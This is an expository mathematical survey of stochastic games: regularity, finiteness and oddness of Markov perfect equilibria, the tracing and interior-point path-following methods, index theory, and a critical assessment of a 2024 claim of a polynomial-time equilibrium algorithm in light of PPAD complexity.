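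Single-period deviations also make the full-rank step easier to understand. With the strategies fixed, each list of current payoffs produces one list of auxiliary payoffs, which include the value of future play. Doraszelski and Escobar show that this relation is invertible. To recover the current payoffs from any list of auxiliary payoffs, we average the auxiliary payoffs according to the players' strategies to get the value of each state, then subtract the discounted expected value of the next state from each auxiliary payoff.

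For example, suppose we want to raise the row player's auxiliary payoffs from A by h at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, and leave those from B unchanged. The player's value then rises by about 0.414h, and half of this increase carries over to every outcome except (A,A). The current payoffs must therefore rise by h at (A,A) and by about 0.79h when only the row player chooses A, and fall by about 0.21h when the row player chooses B. We can make any change in the auxiliary games this way, so they can vary as freely as ordinary one-shot games.

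Doraszelski and Escobar show that almost every stochastic game has only regular equilibria. They first consider games with an equilibrium in which some unused action is also a best reply. As in Harsanyi's proof, these games form a set of lower dimension. In the remaining games, unused actions are strictly worse, so they can delete those actions and consider only equilibria that use every action.

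For these equilibria, Doraszelski and Escobar apply the transversality theorem, a generalisation of Sard's theorem. If the derivative of a system with respect to strategies and payoffs together has full rank at every solution, then for almost every choice of payoffs, the derivative with respect to strategies alone also has full rank at every solution. The joint derivative has full rank here because the relation between current and auxiliary payoffs is invertible.

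The games with only regular equilibria form an open set of full measure, which is therefore dense. Each of these games has finitely many equilibria, so finiteness also holds for an open and dense set of games. Haller and Lagunoff had left open whether this was true.

### Small changes and private shocks

A regular equilibrium moves smoothly when payoffs, discount factors or transition probabilities change slightly, and no other equilibrium appears close to it. So when economists estimate payoffs from data, small errors in the estimates lead to small errors in the predicted equilibrium.

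Regular equilibria also persist when small private shocks are added to payoffs. In every period, each player's payoffs change by small random amounts that only that player observes. A player then almost always has a single best action, but opponents who can't see the shock can predict only how likely each action is. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium of a one-shot game can be understood as approximating such behaviour, an idea known as purification. Doraszelski and Escobar proved that every regular Markov perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with private shocks, as the shocks become negligible.

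Suppose the shock in the coordination game changes only the payoff from A, by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. A player who chooses A whenever the shock exceeds about 0.17ε chooses it with probability 0.414. This rule is optimal if A's expected payoff without the shock is lower than B's by that same amount, and a small change in the opponent's probability of choosing A is enough to create this difference.

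The fragile equilibrium in which both players always choose B fails this test. If the shocks are symmetric around zero, A is the better action at least about half the time, so the game with shocks has no equilibrium in which both players almost always choose B.

### Games outside the theorems

Both theorems let the payoffs vary freely in every state. In applied models they usually can't, so one may have to check directly whether an equilibrium is regular. Doraszelski and Escobar do this for two competing firms that each decide in every period whether to leave a market. A firm that leaves receives a scrap value, and a firm that remains alone earns monopoly profits for ever. If competing firms earn 0, the monopoly profit is 1 per period, the scrap value is 1/2 and δ = 1/2, then each firm leaves with probability 1/3 in a mixed equilibrium. Its determinant is about −0.10, so the equilibrium is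 regular.

Their other example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players receive 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player receives 1 + g and the other loses g, where g is positive. The state is "on" until someone defects and "off" for ever after. These states have identical payoffs, so the game is exceptional. If δ exceeds g/(1 + g), it has three Markov perfect equilibria, and in all of them both players defect when the state is off. When it is on, they cooperate, defect, or cooperate with probability

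√(g / [δ(1 + g)]),

which is about 0.816 for g = 1 and δ = 3/4. All three equilibria are regular, so they all survive small private shocks. By contrast, V. Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris found a continuum of other equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, none of which can be purified.

Alternating-move games, in which each player's action stays in place until that player's next turn, need a separate finiteness theorem because they have measure zero among stochastic games. The state is the action that the player who is not moving is committed to. Haller and Lagunoff consider a case in which one player has three actions and the other has two. The underlying one-shot game has 6 combinations of actions and therefore 12 payoffs. In the stochastic game, each combination occurs twice, once for each player who might be moving, so there are 24 payoffs. The alternating-move games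 therefore form a set of at most 12 dimensions in a 24-dimensional space of payoffs.

Haller and Lagunoff (2010), in *Markov Perfect equilibria in repeated asynchronous choice games*, proved that these games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria for almost all payoffs of the underlying one-shot game. They also showed that, for almost all of these payoffs, no equilibrium has both players using every action in every state.

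A short calculation shows why. Let W(a) be the first player's continuation value after choosing a, which becomes the state in the next period. If the second player is committed to b, the first player's total payoff from a is u(a, b) + δW(a). A player who mixes between a and a′ must get the same total from both, so

u(a, b) − u(a′, b) = δ[W(a′) − W(a)].

The right-hand side does not depend on b, so if the player mixes between a and a′ in every state, the difference between the current payoffs from a and a′ must be the same whatever the opponent does. This is false for almost all payoffs.

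None of these finiteness theorems determines whether the number of equilibria is odd. Their proofs deal with each equilibrium separately and would also allow a typical game to have two or four. They therefore do not explain why the number stays odd in the game with five equilibria, where raising x past the peak removes four at once. Doraszelski and Escobar credit Herings and Peeters with proving that the number is odd for almost all payoffs, and note that their own definition of regularity could also be used to define an index and prove the same result.

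## Two proofs that the number is odd in stochastic games

Path-following and the Kohlberg–Mertens theorem both prove oddness in one-shot games by connecting a game's equilibria to one another, and both extend to stochastic games.

Herings and Peeters (2004) described the path-following proof as a by-product of their algorithm for computing stationary equilibria. They could not simply adapt the Lemke–Howson algorithm, because it needs the equilibrium conditions to be linear, as they are in two-player one-shot games. In a stochastic game, even one with two players, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown values. Earlier algorithms minimised a function that is zero at equilibria and nowhere else, but they were not guaranteed to reach zero.

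### The stochastic tracing procedure

The tracing procedure, which Harsanyi and Selten presented in a 1988 book, is a way to select one equilibrium of a one-shot game. The players start with a shared guess, called the prior, about what everyone will do. At stage t, each player believes that the opponents follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their actual strategies with probability t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the actual strategies gradually replace the prior.

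In a stochastic game, we also have to decide whether facing the prior today affects a player's chance of facing it tomorrow. Herings and Peeters assume that it does not. In every period, a new lottery determines whether the opponents follow the prior, and the result applies to all of them. Beliefs therefore depend only on the state.

Let p be the prior and σ the actual profile. A player who chooses action a in state s expects the current payoff

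uᵗ(s, a) = (1 − t) · u(s, a, p) + t · u(s, a, σ)

and expects the next state to be s′ with probability

Prᵗ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − t) · Pr(s′ | s, a, p) + t · Pr(s′ | s, a, σ).

An equilibrium at stage t is a solution of

uᵗ(s, a) + δ · Σ Prᵗ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) + λ(s, a) = V(s),

λ(s, a) ≥ 0, σ(s, a) ≥ 0, λ(s, a) · σ(s, a) = 0, Σ σ(s, a) = 1,

for every player, state and action. As before, V is the player's value and λ is an action's shortfall. At t = 1 this is the original game. At t = 0 the opponents' actual strategies have no effect, so each player solves a separate one-person decision problem. At the stages in between, two players can expect different transition probabilities in the same state, so the problem is not an ordinary stochastic game. Herings and Peeters interpret it as a step in the players' reasoning.

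In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), with δ = 1/2, A is the better action against an opponent who chooses A with probability above √2 − 1 (about 0.414), and B is better below that. Suppose that, in the prior, the column player chooses A with probability 0.5 and the row player with probability 0.6. Both players then choose A at t = 0. As t rises, each expects A with greater probability, so they keep choosing it, and the path ends at the equilibrium in which both always play A.

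A second arc starts from always B at t = 1. As t falls, the prior gains weight and both players expect A more often. The column player, who has the more optimistic prior, becomes indifferent first, at t ≈ 0.31. With t fixed at that value, the column player's probability of A rises from 0 to about 0.22, which makes the row player indifferent too. Both then mix as t returns to 1, where the arc ends at the mixed equilibrium. If both prior probabilities were below 0.414, the path from t = 0 would instead lead to always B, and the other arc would join always A to the mixed equilibrium.

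### Why the solutions form arcs and loops

Suppose we choose, for each player and state, a set of actions that the player may use. There are m actions in total, counted separately for each player and state, and k player-state pairs. The unknowns are m probabilities, m shortfalls, k values and t. There are m payoff equations and k equations that make the probabilities add up to 1. Another m equations set the shortfall to zero for each permitted action and the probability to zero for every other action. There is one more unknown than there are equations, so we expect the solutions to form curves.

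Herings and Peeters prove that the solutions form smooth curves for almost all payoffs by varying the payoffs. Suppose a player receives a bonus for choosing a particular action in a particular state, whatever the opponents do. For given values and strategies, this changes one payoff equation by the amount of the bonus and leaves the others unchanged at every stage t. The equations are therefore independent, and the result follows from the transversality theorem.

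A curve for one choice of permitted actions can stop before t reaches 0 or 1 only if one of the inequalities becomes an equality:

- The probability of a permitted action falls to zero. The path continues with that action removed from the permitted set.
- The shortfall of another action falls to zero. The path continues with that action added to the set.

Each extra equality uses up one degree of freedom, so one equality occurs only at isolated points, and for almost all payoffs two never occur together. At a point with one extra equality, the path continues in exactly one way, although it may have a kink. Probabilities, values and shortfalls are bounded, so the solution set consists of finitely many arcs and loops, and the arcs can end only at t = 0 or t = 1.

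Exactly one arc starts at t = 0. If a player had two optimal actions in some state, every mixture of them would be optimal, and there would be infinitely many solutions at t = 0. But for almost all payoffs, the solutions at t = 0 are isolated, so each player has exactly one optimal action in each state.

All other ends are at t = 1, and they are exactly the stationary equilibria of the original game. The total number of ends is even by the parity principle, and one is at t = 0, so the number of stationary equilibria is odd. Herings and Peeters state as a corollary that, with transition probabilities and the discount factor fixed, the number of stationary equilibria is odd for an open set of payoffs with full measure. This sharpens Haller and Lagunoff's finiteness theorem.

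### Following the path by computer

The path from t = 0 always reaches an equilibrium in such games, and Herings and Peeters describe their method as the first globally convergent algorithm for general stochastic games. It could be slow to switch between systems of equations at every kink. With three players, two states and two actions each, there are already 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of permitted actions. They avoid the switching by replacing each probability and its shortfall with a single number α:

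σ = max(0, α)² and λ = max(0, −α)².

At least one of these is always zero, as the conditions require. An action starts being used when its α rises above zero and stops being used when α falls below zero. Squaring removes the kinks, so standard software can follow the path.

In the tests reported in 2000, Herings and Peeters generated five random games of this size with δ = 0.95 and used five random priors for each. Each of the 25 runs took between 0.77 and 1.65 seconds. They found an average of 1.6 different equilibria per game, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the counts must have been 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Since a game with random payoffs almost surely has an odd number of equilibria, the game in which they found two must have at least one more that they did not reach from any of its five priors.

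Dang, Herings and Li (2020), in *An Interior-Point Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, use logarithms to keep the path smooth, much as Harsanyi did for one-shot games. In each state, a player maximises

(1 − t) · expected auxiliary payoff + t² · Σ x⁰(a) · log σ(a),

where x⁰ is any strategy that uses every action. This time t falls from 1 to 0. At t = 1 the unique solution is x⁰, so the path can start anywhere inside the strategy space, whereas the tracing procedure first has to solve a decision problem for each player. For positive t the players use every action, so the path never reaches a boundary and there are no kinks.

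Dang and colleagues also add a small random payoff term that is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. With this term, the method works for every finite discounted stochastic game, including the exceptional ones, although they never needed it in their experiments. The method took 18 to 35 per cent as long as their implementation of the tracing procedure on five small examples, and about 9 to 47 per cent as long on random games.

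The time still grows quickly with the size of the game. With five players and five states, it rose from about half an hour for five actions to more than seven and a half hours for eight.

One of the small examples uses Myerson's three-action game, discussed earlier under proper equilibria, with transitions that do not depend on the actions. The path ended at always playing B, which is perfect but not proper, so even a path that stays inside the strategy space can lead to an implausible equilibrium.

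The logarithmic path gives another proof of oddness when combined with Doraszelski and Escobar's theorem that almost every stochastic game has only regular equilibria. Exactly one arc ends at each regular equilibrium at t = 0, by the implicit function theorem. Only one arc starts at t = 1, so Harsanyi's parity argument applies.

Steffen Eibelshäuser and co-authors added a logarithmic term to the tracing procedure. Economists also use homotopies to see how equilibria change with a model's parameters. *A User’s Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* recommends this especially for games with several equilibria.

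### Coding an equilibrium state by state

Another proof applies the Kohlberg–Mertens construction in every state. Its codes use payoffs from the auxiliary games, which include the value of future play.

Fix the transition probabilities and the discount factor. As in the one-shot construction, split each player's current payoff from action a in state s into its plain average g(s, a) over the opponents' actions and a remainder r. At a stationary equilibrium σ with values V, the payoff from a in the auxiliary game is

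Q(s, a) = g(s, a) + r(s, a, σ) + δ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a, σ) · V(s′).

The code is the probability of the action plus this payoff:

z(s, a) = σ(s, a) + Q(s, a).

We can recover the equilibrium and the game from the codes and the remainders. In each state, exactly one number v(s) satisfies

Σ max(0, z(s, a) − v(s)) = 1.

As before, this number is the player's equilibrium payoff, here the value of state s, and the positive parts of z − v are the probabilities. The auxiliary payoffs are min(z, v). Subtracting the remainder and the discounted value of the next state gives the averages:

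g(s, a) = min(z(s, a), v(s)) − r(s, a, σ) − δ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a, σ) · v(s′).

In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), always B has a value of 2. Against an opponent who plays B, action A yields 1 in the auxiliary game and B yields 2. The codes are therefore z(A) = 0 + 1 = 1 and z(B) = 1 + 2 = 3. The equation for v gives 3 − v = 1, so v = 2, and the auxiliary payoffs are min(1, 2) = 1 and min(3, 2) = 2. The remainders against B are −1 for A and 1/2 for B, and play returns to state 1 in both cases, which is worth 2/2 = 1. The averages are therefore

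g(A) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and g(B) = 2 − 1/2 − 1 = 1/2,

as they were in the original game. Always A generates the same auxiliary game, but its codes are 3 and 1, so the codes distinguish the two equilibria.

It remains to show that every list of codes and remainders comes from an equilibrium. The formulas above give v, σ and g for any such list. In the resulting game, if v is the value of future play, each action yields min(z, v). This equals v(s) for every action in use, so v satisfies the value equation for σ. Because δ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so v is the value of σ. No action yields more than v(s), so σ is a Markov perfect equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle.

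The map is continuous in both directions, so the equilibrium graph of stochastic games of a given size is homeomorphic to the space of games, as in the one-shot case.

Each v(s) depends only on the player's codes in state s, so we can find it without solving the equations for all states together, which calculating values from payoffs normally requires. Once every v(s) is known, the formula for g gives the payoffs directly. The circularity that makes value iteration fail is therefore not a problem here.

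This correspondence is closely related to the global Newton method. *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003) uses the Kohlberg–Mertens theorem to compute an equilibrium of a one-shot game by following a path. *Global Newton method for stochastic games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) extends the method to Markov perfect equilibria.

### Shrinking the discount factor to zero

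Let f be the map that keeps the remainders fixed and sends the codes z to the averages g. The points that f sends to a game are the codes of its equilibria. To find the degree of f, we replace δ in the formula for g by a smaller number d and let d fall to 0. At d = 0 the future has no value, and f separates into one-shot maps, one for each state. Each of these has degree one, so their product, which is the degree of the combined map, is also one.

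This deformation preserves the degree only if codes that f sends to a bounded set of games stay in a bounded set as d falls. To check this, let w = min(z, v). In each state at least one action has a code above v, since the positive parts of z − v add up to 1. For that action w = v, so v(s) is the largest w in the state. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all of a player's states and actions, we have

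‖v‖ ≤ ‖w‖.

Let R be the largest remainder in absolute value. At the state and action where |w| is largest, the remainder and the future can offset at most R + d‖v‖, so

‖g‖ ≥ ‖w‖ − R − d‖v‖ ≥ (1 − δ)‖w‖ − R.

Codes exceed w by at most 1, which gives

‖z‖ ≤ 1 + (‖g‖ + R)/(1 − δ).

This bound holds for every d between 0 and δ, so no solution escapes to infinity and f has degree one. The one-shot maps can then be deformed into the identity as before, so both parts of the Kohlberg–Mertens theorem hold for stochastic games.

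The bound fails at δ = 1. If we add a constant c to all of a player's codes in every state, every v rises by c and the probabilities stay the same. The averages rise by only (1 − δ)c, because the remaining δc comes from higher continuation values. At δ = 1 the averages do not change, so f would send an unbounded line of codes to the same game.

Discounting therefore enters the proof three times. It makes the values unique, reduces the equilibrium conditions to single-period deviations and keeps the codes bounded.

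### Finiteness, oddness and signs

As long as the set of used actions does not change, v and σ are linear in the codes, so f is a polynomial map. It contains no ratios of polynomials like those in Haller and Lagunoff's proof, because v is already known. As in one-shot games, Sard's theorem and the bound on the codes then imply that almost every game has finitely many equilibria.

Each of these equilibria has index +1 or −1, and the indices add up to the degree, which is 1, so the number of equilibria is odd.

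Because this argument holds the remainders fixed, it shows that for any remainders, the number of equilibria is finite and odd for almost every choice of averages. The result therefore applies to models in which everything is fixed except an amount subtracted from each player's payoff for each action, provided these amounts can vary independently across players, states and actions. It does not apply to alternating-move games, where the same payoffs must occur in several states.

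The equilibrium graph has sharp edges where an unused action's code equals v, because the formula for f changes there. To get a smooth graph for one-shot games, Solan and Solan (2018), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games*, replaced best replies with a rule that makes each action's probability proportional to exp(n × payoff). They showed that the resulting smooth graphs converge uniformly to the original one as n grows. The same rule works in each state of a stochastic game if it uses auxiliary payoffs instead of one-shot payoffs.

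For the coordination game that ends after (A,A), the derivative of f with respect to the codes in state 1 gives these signs:

| Equilibrium | Code of A | Code of B | Value v | Determinant | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Mixed | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.17 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Always B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | +1 |

An equilibrium has index +1 if every player has one strictly best action in each state. Small changes in the codes then leave the probabilities unchanged, and each player contributes a factor det(I − δT) to the determinant, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. This factor is positive because it equals 1 at δ = 0 and cannot reach zero while δ is below 1. In almost every stochastic game, all pure stationary equilibria are of this kind. Such a game with k ≥ 1 pure stationary equilibria therefore has at least k − 1 mixed stationary equilibria with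 index −1, as in the one-shot case.

### How four equilibria can disappear at once

The signs explain what happens in the earlier game with five equilibria. At x = 1/24, each player is indifferent if the other chooses A with probability 1/7 or 1/5. A is better when this probability is between the two values, and B is better when it is outside them.

If both players use 1/7, a small rise in one player's probability of A makes A better for the other, as in a coordination game. If both use 1/5, such a rise makes B better for the other, as in a game where players want to make different choices. The index is −1 in both cases. If one uses 1/7 and the other 1/5, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies, so the index is +1. Two equilibria are of this kind, so the indices of the four mixed equilibria add up to 0. The equilibrium in which both players always choose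 B has index +1.

When x rises past its peak, the four mixed equilibria merge and vanish without changing the sum of the signs. If only one player's payoff at (B,B) rises, they vanish in two pairs, each with one positive and one negative equilibrium.

Changing the discount factor while keeping x = 1/24 shows the deformation from the proof at work:

| Discount factor | Stationary equilibria | Indices |
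|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | always A, always B, one mixed | +1, +1, −1 |
| Between 0.25 and about 0.506 | always B, four mixed | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Above about 0.506 | always B | +1 |

Always A stops being an equilibrium at δ = 1/4, where playing B once, which yields 3/2 and keeps the game going, is worth as much as taking 2 and ending the game. Three mixed equilibria replace it, with indices +1, +1 and −1. At δ of about 0.506, all four mixed equilibria merge and disappear. The number of equilibria goes from three to five to one, but their indices still sum to 1.

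### Equilibria that survive small changes

The degree argument also applies to exceptional games. As with one-shot games, the equilibria form finitely many connected components whose indices add up to 1, so at least one component has a non-zero index.

Such a component survives every sufficiently small change in the payoffs, for the same reason as before. The map f also varies continuously with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so the component survives small changes in those too.

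At the peak value of x, the game above has two equilibria. The equilibrium "always B" has index +1 and is robust. The mixed equilibrium has index 0, and any increase in x removes it.

An algorithm can fail to find an equilibrium that is robust in this sense. In the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, the only stationary equilibrium must have index +1, so a nearby equilibrium exists after any small change to the game. But value iteration cycles and never reaches the stationary equilibrium.

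Families of games with tied payoffs need an argument that does not vary each payoff separately. *Browder's Theorem with General Parameter Space* (Solan and Solan, 2021) provides one. Felix Browder proved in 1960 that if a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself also depends continuously on a parameter between 0 and 1, then some connected set of pairs (parameter, fixed point) covers every parameter value. Solan and Solan extended this to any compact, connected parameter set.

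The fixed points of Deng and colleagues' map are the stationary equilibria, and the map varies continuously with the game. So for any compact connected family of discounted stochastic games, some connected set of pairs (game, equilibrium) includes an equilibrium of every game in the family. One such family is the set of all alternating-move games of a given size with payoffs between −1 and 1 and a fixed discount factor.

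The discount factor can also be the parameter, as long as it stays below some fixed number less than 1. In the game with x = 1/24, always playing B is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so it forms a connected set of this kind by itself. In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), each of the three equilibria forms such a set. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of A rises continuously from 1/3 at δ = 0 to 0.414 at δ = 1/2 and about 0.80 at δ = 0.9.

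## The equilibrium bundle paper and its claim of a fast algorithm

The path-following methods for stochastic games lead to an equilibrium for almost all payoffs, but nobody has shown that the paths are always short. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) claim in *Geometric Structure and Polynomial-time Algorithm of Game Equilibria* that their method is fast for every game. They also prove existence and oddness theorems using a geometric object they call the equilibrium bundle.

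The existence proof needs only a small repair, and earlier theorems fill the gaps in the oddness proof. The paper's argument does not establish its claim of a fast algorithm. If true, the claim would overturn a widely held belief in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

### Relaxing the equilibrium conditions

In Herings and Peeters' system of equations, each action's probability times its shortfall equals zero, so players use only the best actions. Sun and colleagues replace this zero with a barrier parameter μ ≥ 0, with a separate parameter for each player's action in each state. The name comes from interior-point methods in optimisation, which keep a solution away from the boundary using a barrier that they gradually remove.

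As before, let Q(s, a) be a player's total payoff from choosing action a once in state s and then returning to the stationary profile σ. The pair (σ, μ) belongs to the equilibrium bundle if, for every player and state, some number c(s) ≥ 0 satisfies

μ(s, a) = σ(s, a) · [c(s) + max over b of Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

for every action a. If every μ is zero, the bracket must be zero for each action in use. That action then has no shortfall, so σ is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Conversely, every Markov perfect equilibrium satisfies the equations with μ = 0 and c = 0.

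Any profile σ belongs to the bundle when paired with suitable barrier parameters. For example, suppose both players mix evenly in the coordination game that ends after (A,A), with δ = 1/2. Choosing A once is worth 1.3 and choosing B once is worth 1.1, so the barrier parameters for A and B are 0.5c and 0.5c + 0.1, for any c ≥ 0. Sun and colleagues call the set of all barrier parameters that fit a given profile its fibre.

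The smallest point of the fibre has c = 0. Its entries for one player and state add up to max Q − V, the most the player can gain in that state by deviating for one period. In the example, this is 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. Finding an equilibrium therefore means finding a profile for which all entries of the smallest point are zero.

Part of this construction is much older in one-shot games, where setting all barrier parameters to t/(1 − t) gives exactly the equations of Harsanyi's logarithmic games. Dang and colleagues' interior-point method already uses logarithms in stochastic games. Sun and colleagues add the idea of treating all barrier parameters together as one geometric object and moving along its fibres.

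For the coordination game that ends after (A,A), we can calculate the points with equal barrier parameters exactly. Both players must use the same probability p of A, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's version of the one-shot game, and

μ = p(1 − p)(p² + 2p − 1) / [(1 + p²)(2p − 1)].

| Barrier parameter μ | Probabilities of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.12, 0.37, 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.41, 0.99 |
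| 0 | 0, 0.414, 1 |

One arc starts near p = 1/2 when μ is very large and ends at the always-A equilibrium. The other joins the always-B equilibrium to the mixed one and turns around at μ ≈ 0.155. There are three solutions below that value of μ, two at it, and one above it.

### The existence proof

For positive barrier parameters, the existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem. Given a profile σ, we first calculate the payoffs Q. For each player and state, we then look for a number w above all of these payoffs that satisfies

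Σ μ(s, a) / [w − Q(s, a)] = 1.

The left-hand side falls continuously from infinity to zero as w rises from the highest payoff to infinity, so exactly one w satisfies the equation. The terms of the sum are positive and add up to 1, so we can use them as the new probabilities. This defines a continuous map from profiles to profiles, and its fixed points are the profiles in the bundle with the given μ.

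Sun and colleagues state the result for all non-negative barrier parameters, but the argument does not cover μ = 0. In that case the left-hand side is zero for every w, so the map is undefined. Selten's limit argument covers this case if the barrier parameters, rather than the minimum probabilities, shrink to zero.

Like Deng and colleagues' existence proof, this one uses Brouwer's theorem instead of Kakutani's, because the barrier gives each player a single reply to every profile.

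### What "almost always" means in the oddness theorem

The oddness proof follows Harsanyi's. It fixes positive proportions between the barrier parameters and multiplies them all by a common factor m. When m is very large, payoffs hardly matter and the probabilities are close to the chosen proportions, so exactly one branch of the solution curve comes from infinity. The number of ends at any chosen lower value of m is then odd, by Harsanyi's parity argument.

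To conclude that the number of solutions is odd, we also need each solution to be the end of exactly one branch. Sun and colleagues argue that this is "almost always" the case, because almost all points on an algebraic variety (a set defined by polynomial equations) are non-singular.

That argument does not settle the case that matters, μ = 0. This is a single point in the space of barrier parameters, so exceptions could occur there even if they are rare on the bundle as a whole. We therefore cannot infer anything about the equilibria of a particular game from a statement about almost all barrier parameters.

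The one-shot game that pays both players 1 at (A,A) and 0 elsewhere shows the difference. With equal barrier parameters, both players choose A with the same probability p, and

μ = p²(1 − p)/(2p − 1).

For every positive μ, exactly one p between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation, so the number of solutions is odd. This p approaches 1 as μ falls to zero. At μ = 0 there are two solutions, (A,A) and (B,B). If the barrier parameters stay in fixed positive proportions, no curve ends at (B,B), because near (B,B) the equations would require each player's probability of A to exceed the ratio of A's barrier parameter to B's.

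The theorem is correct if "almost always" refers to payoffs. Doraszelski and Escobar proved that almost every game has only regular equilibria. Exactly one branch ends at each regular equilibrium.

*A path-following framework on fiber bundle for variational inequalities* (Sun, 2026) states a more careful version. It requires positive barrier parameters and assumes that every solution is non-singular. The proof uses the fixed-point index: each solution contributes +1 or −1, and the contributions sum to 1. By Sard's theorem, non-singularity holds for almost all positive barrier parameters, but at μ = 0 it remains an assumption about the problem.

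A variational inequality is the problem of finding a point x* in a convex set such that H(x*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in the set, where H is a given continuous map. If x* is a strategy profile and H gives the negatives of the payoffs Q, this condition means that no player can gain by deviating for one period. Sun's 2026 framework therefore includes Markov perfect equilibria as a special case.

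### A singularity test that omits future values

In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues test whether a point is singular by differentiating the equations state by state, holding the continuation values fixed. They say they ignore how changing strategies affects these values. This omission doesn't affect the test in a one-shot game, but in a stochastic game the test can classify a singular point as nonsingular, or the reverse.

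Consider the earlier game with up to five equilibria, where x is each player's payoff at (B,B) and the discount factor is 1/2. Against an opponent who chooses A with probability q, the advantage of A over B is

q/2 − (1 − q)x − qV/2,

where V is the player's value.

With V fixed, the derivative of this advantage with respect to q is 1/2 + x − V/2. At the peak value of x, about 0.0429, the four mixed equilibria merge into one with q ≈ 0.172 and V ≈ 0.586, and this derivative is exactly 1/4. The test therefore classifies the equilibrium as non-singular. But V rises with q, which contributes −1/4, so the full derivative is zero. The equilibrium disappears if x increases at all.

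The opposite error occurs at x = 0, where the players have a mixed equilibrium with q = 1/3 and V = 1. In the auxiliary game, A and B give the same payoff whatever the opponent does, so the derivative with V fixed is zero and the test classifies the equilibrium as singular. But the full derivative is −0.45, so the equilibrium is isolated and moves smoothly with the payoffs.

| x | q at the mixed equilibrium | Derivative with V fixed | Full derivative |
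|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0429 | 0.172 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.45 |

The oddness proof uses this test to apply the implicit function theorem, so for games with more than one period the proof needs the full derivative instead. Doraszelski and Escobar define regularity using the full derivative, so their theorem also fills this gap. Sun's 2026 framework differentiates the whole map H, so the derivative includes the effect on future values.

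Herings and Peeters had already proved in 2004 that the number of equilibria is odd for almost all payoffs. Sun and colleagues do not cite them, and the 2024 theorem covers no additional games.

### Where the values come from

Calculating Q requires the values of the current strategies. The algorithm finds them by dynamic programming. With σ fixed, it repeatedly replaces V with D(V), the right-hand side of the value equation. It does not solve the auxiliary games anew in every round, which is the step that makes value iteration cycle. D is a contraction, so the iteration converges to the values of σ. Sun and colleagues add that it converges from above if it starts in the "policy cone", the set of all V with V ≥ D(V). The values of σ are the lowest point of this cone. A second set, the "best response cone", contains every V that is at least as high as the payoff from each action when V is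 the value of future play. The profile σ is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when its values lie in the best response cone.

In the coordination game that ends after (A,A), suppose both players mix evenly. Then D(V) = 0.75 + 0.375V, so the policy cone is V ≥ 1.2. Action A yields 1 + V/4 and B yields 0.5 + V/2, so the best response cone is V ≥ 4/3. The value 1.2 lies outside the best response cone, so mixing evenly is not an equilibrium. If both players always choose B, both cones are V ≥ 2, and the value 2 lies in the best response cone, as it should at an equilibrium.

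The algorithm combines this calculation with two other steps. It first holds the barrier parameters fixed and adjusts the strategies by a gradient method until they satisfy the equations. Then it lowers the barrier parameters and moves the strategies along the bundle. Near a singular point, it adds a multiple of σ to μ, which moves it to another point of the same fibre. This avoids the singular point without changing the strategies.

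Sun and colleagues prove that if the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every state, the values converge to those of an equilibrium. So the difficult part is finding such strategies, and the running time depends mainly on how long that takes.

### End-of-the-Line and the class PPAD

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm that reaches any precision ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. Sun and colleagues claim an FPTAS for Markov perfect equilibria, where precision ε means that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. They conclude that PPAD = FP, where FP is the class of search problems solvable in polynomial time.

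Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 through a problem called End-of-the-Line, which concerns a directed graph whose vertices are strings of n bits. Each vertex has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated points. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. By the parity principle, the number of other ends is odd, so there is at least one.

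The graph is given as a small circuit that computes the neighbours of any vertex, rather than as a list. This makes the problem difficult because with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ vertices, and following the line one vertex at a time could take longer than the age of the universe. A problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure can turn it into End-of-the-Line. It is PPAD-complete if every other problem in PPAD can also be turned into it in the same way, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

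The paths in the Lemke–Howson algorithm have the artificial equilibrium as their known endpoint and the Nash equilibria as their other endpoints. The parity argument that proves the number of Nash equilibria is odd therefore also places the problem of finding one in PPAD.

As noted earlier, finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not always make the problem easier:

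- Approximation is PPAD-complete if the precision ε shrinks like 1 over a polynomial in the size of the game. An FPTAS for these games would therefore imply PPAD = FP.
- Approximation can be hard even if ε is a fixed constant. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved this for games with many players, each of whom has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

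Deng and colleagues proved that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete as well. The problem is PPAD-hard because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state and no weight on the future. To show that the problem is also in PPAD, they used their extension of Nash's map. Because there is a bound on how fast this map can change, they could reduce the search for an approximate fixed point to End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. In this sense, approximating an equilibrium is no harder in a stochastic game than in a one-shot game, even though the continuation values in a stochastic game are not given in advance.

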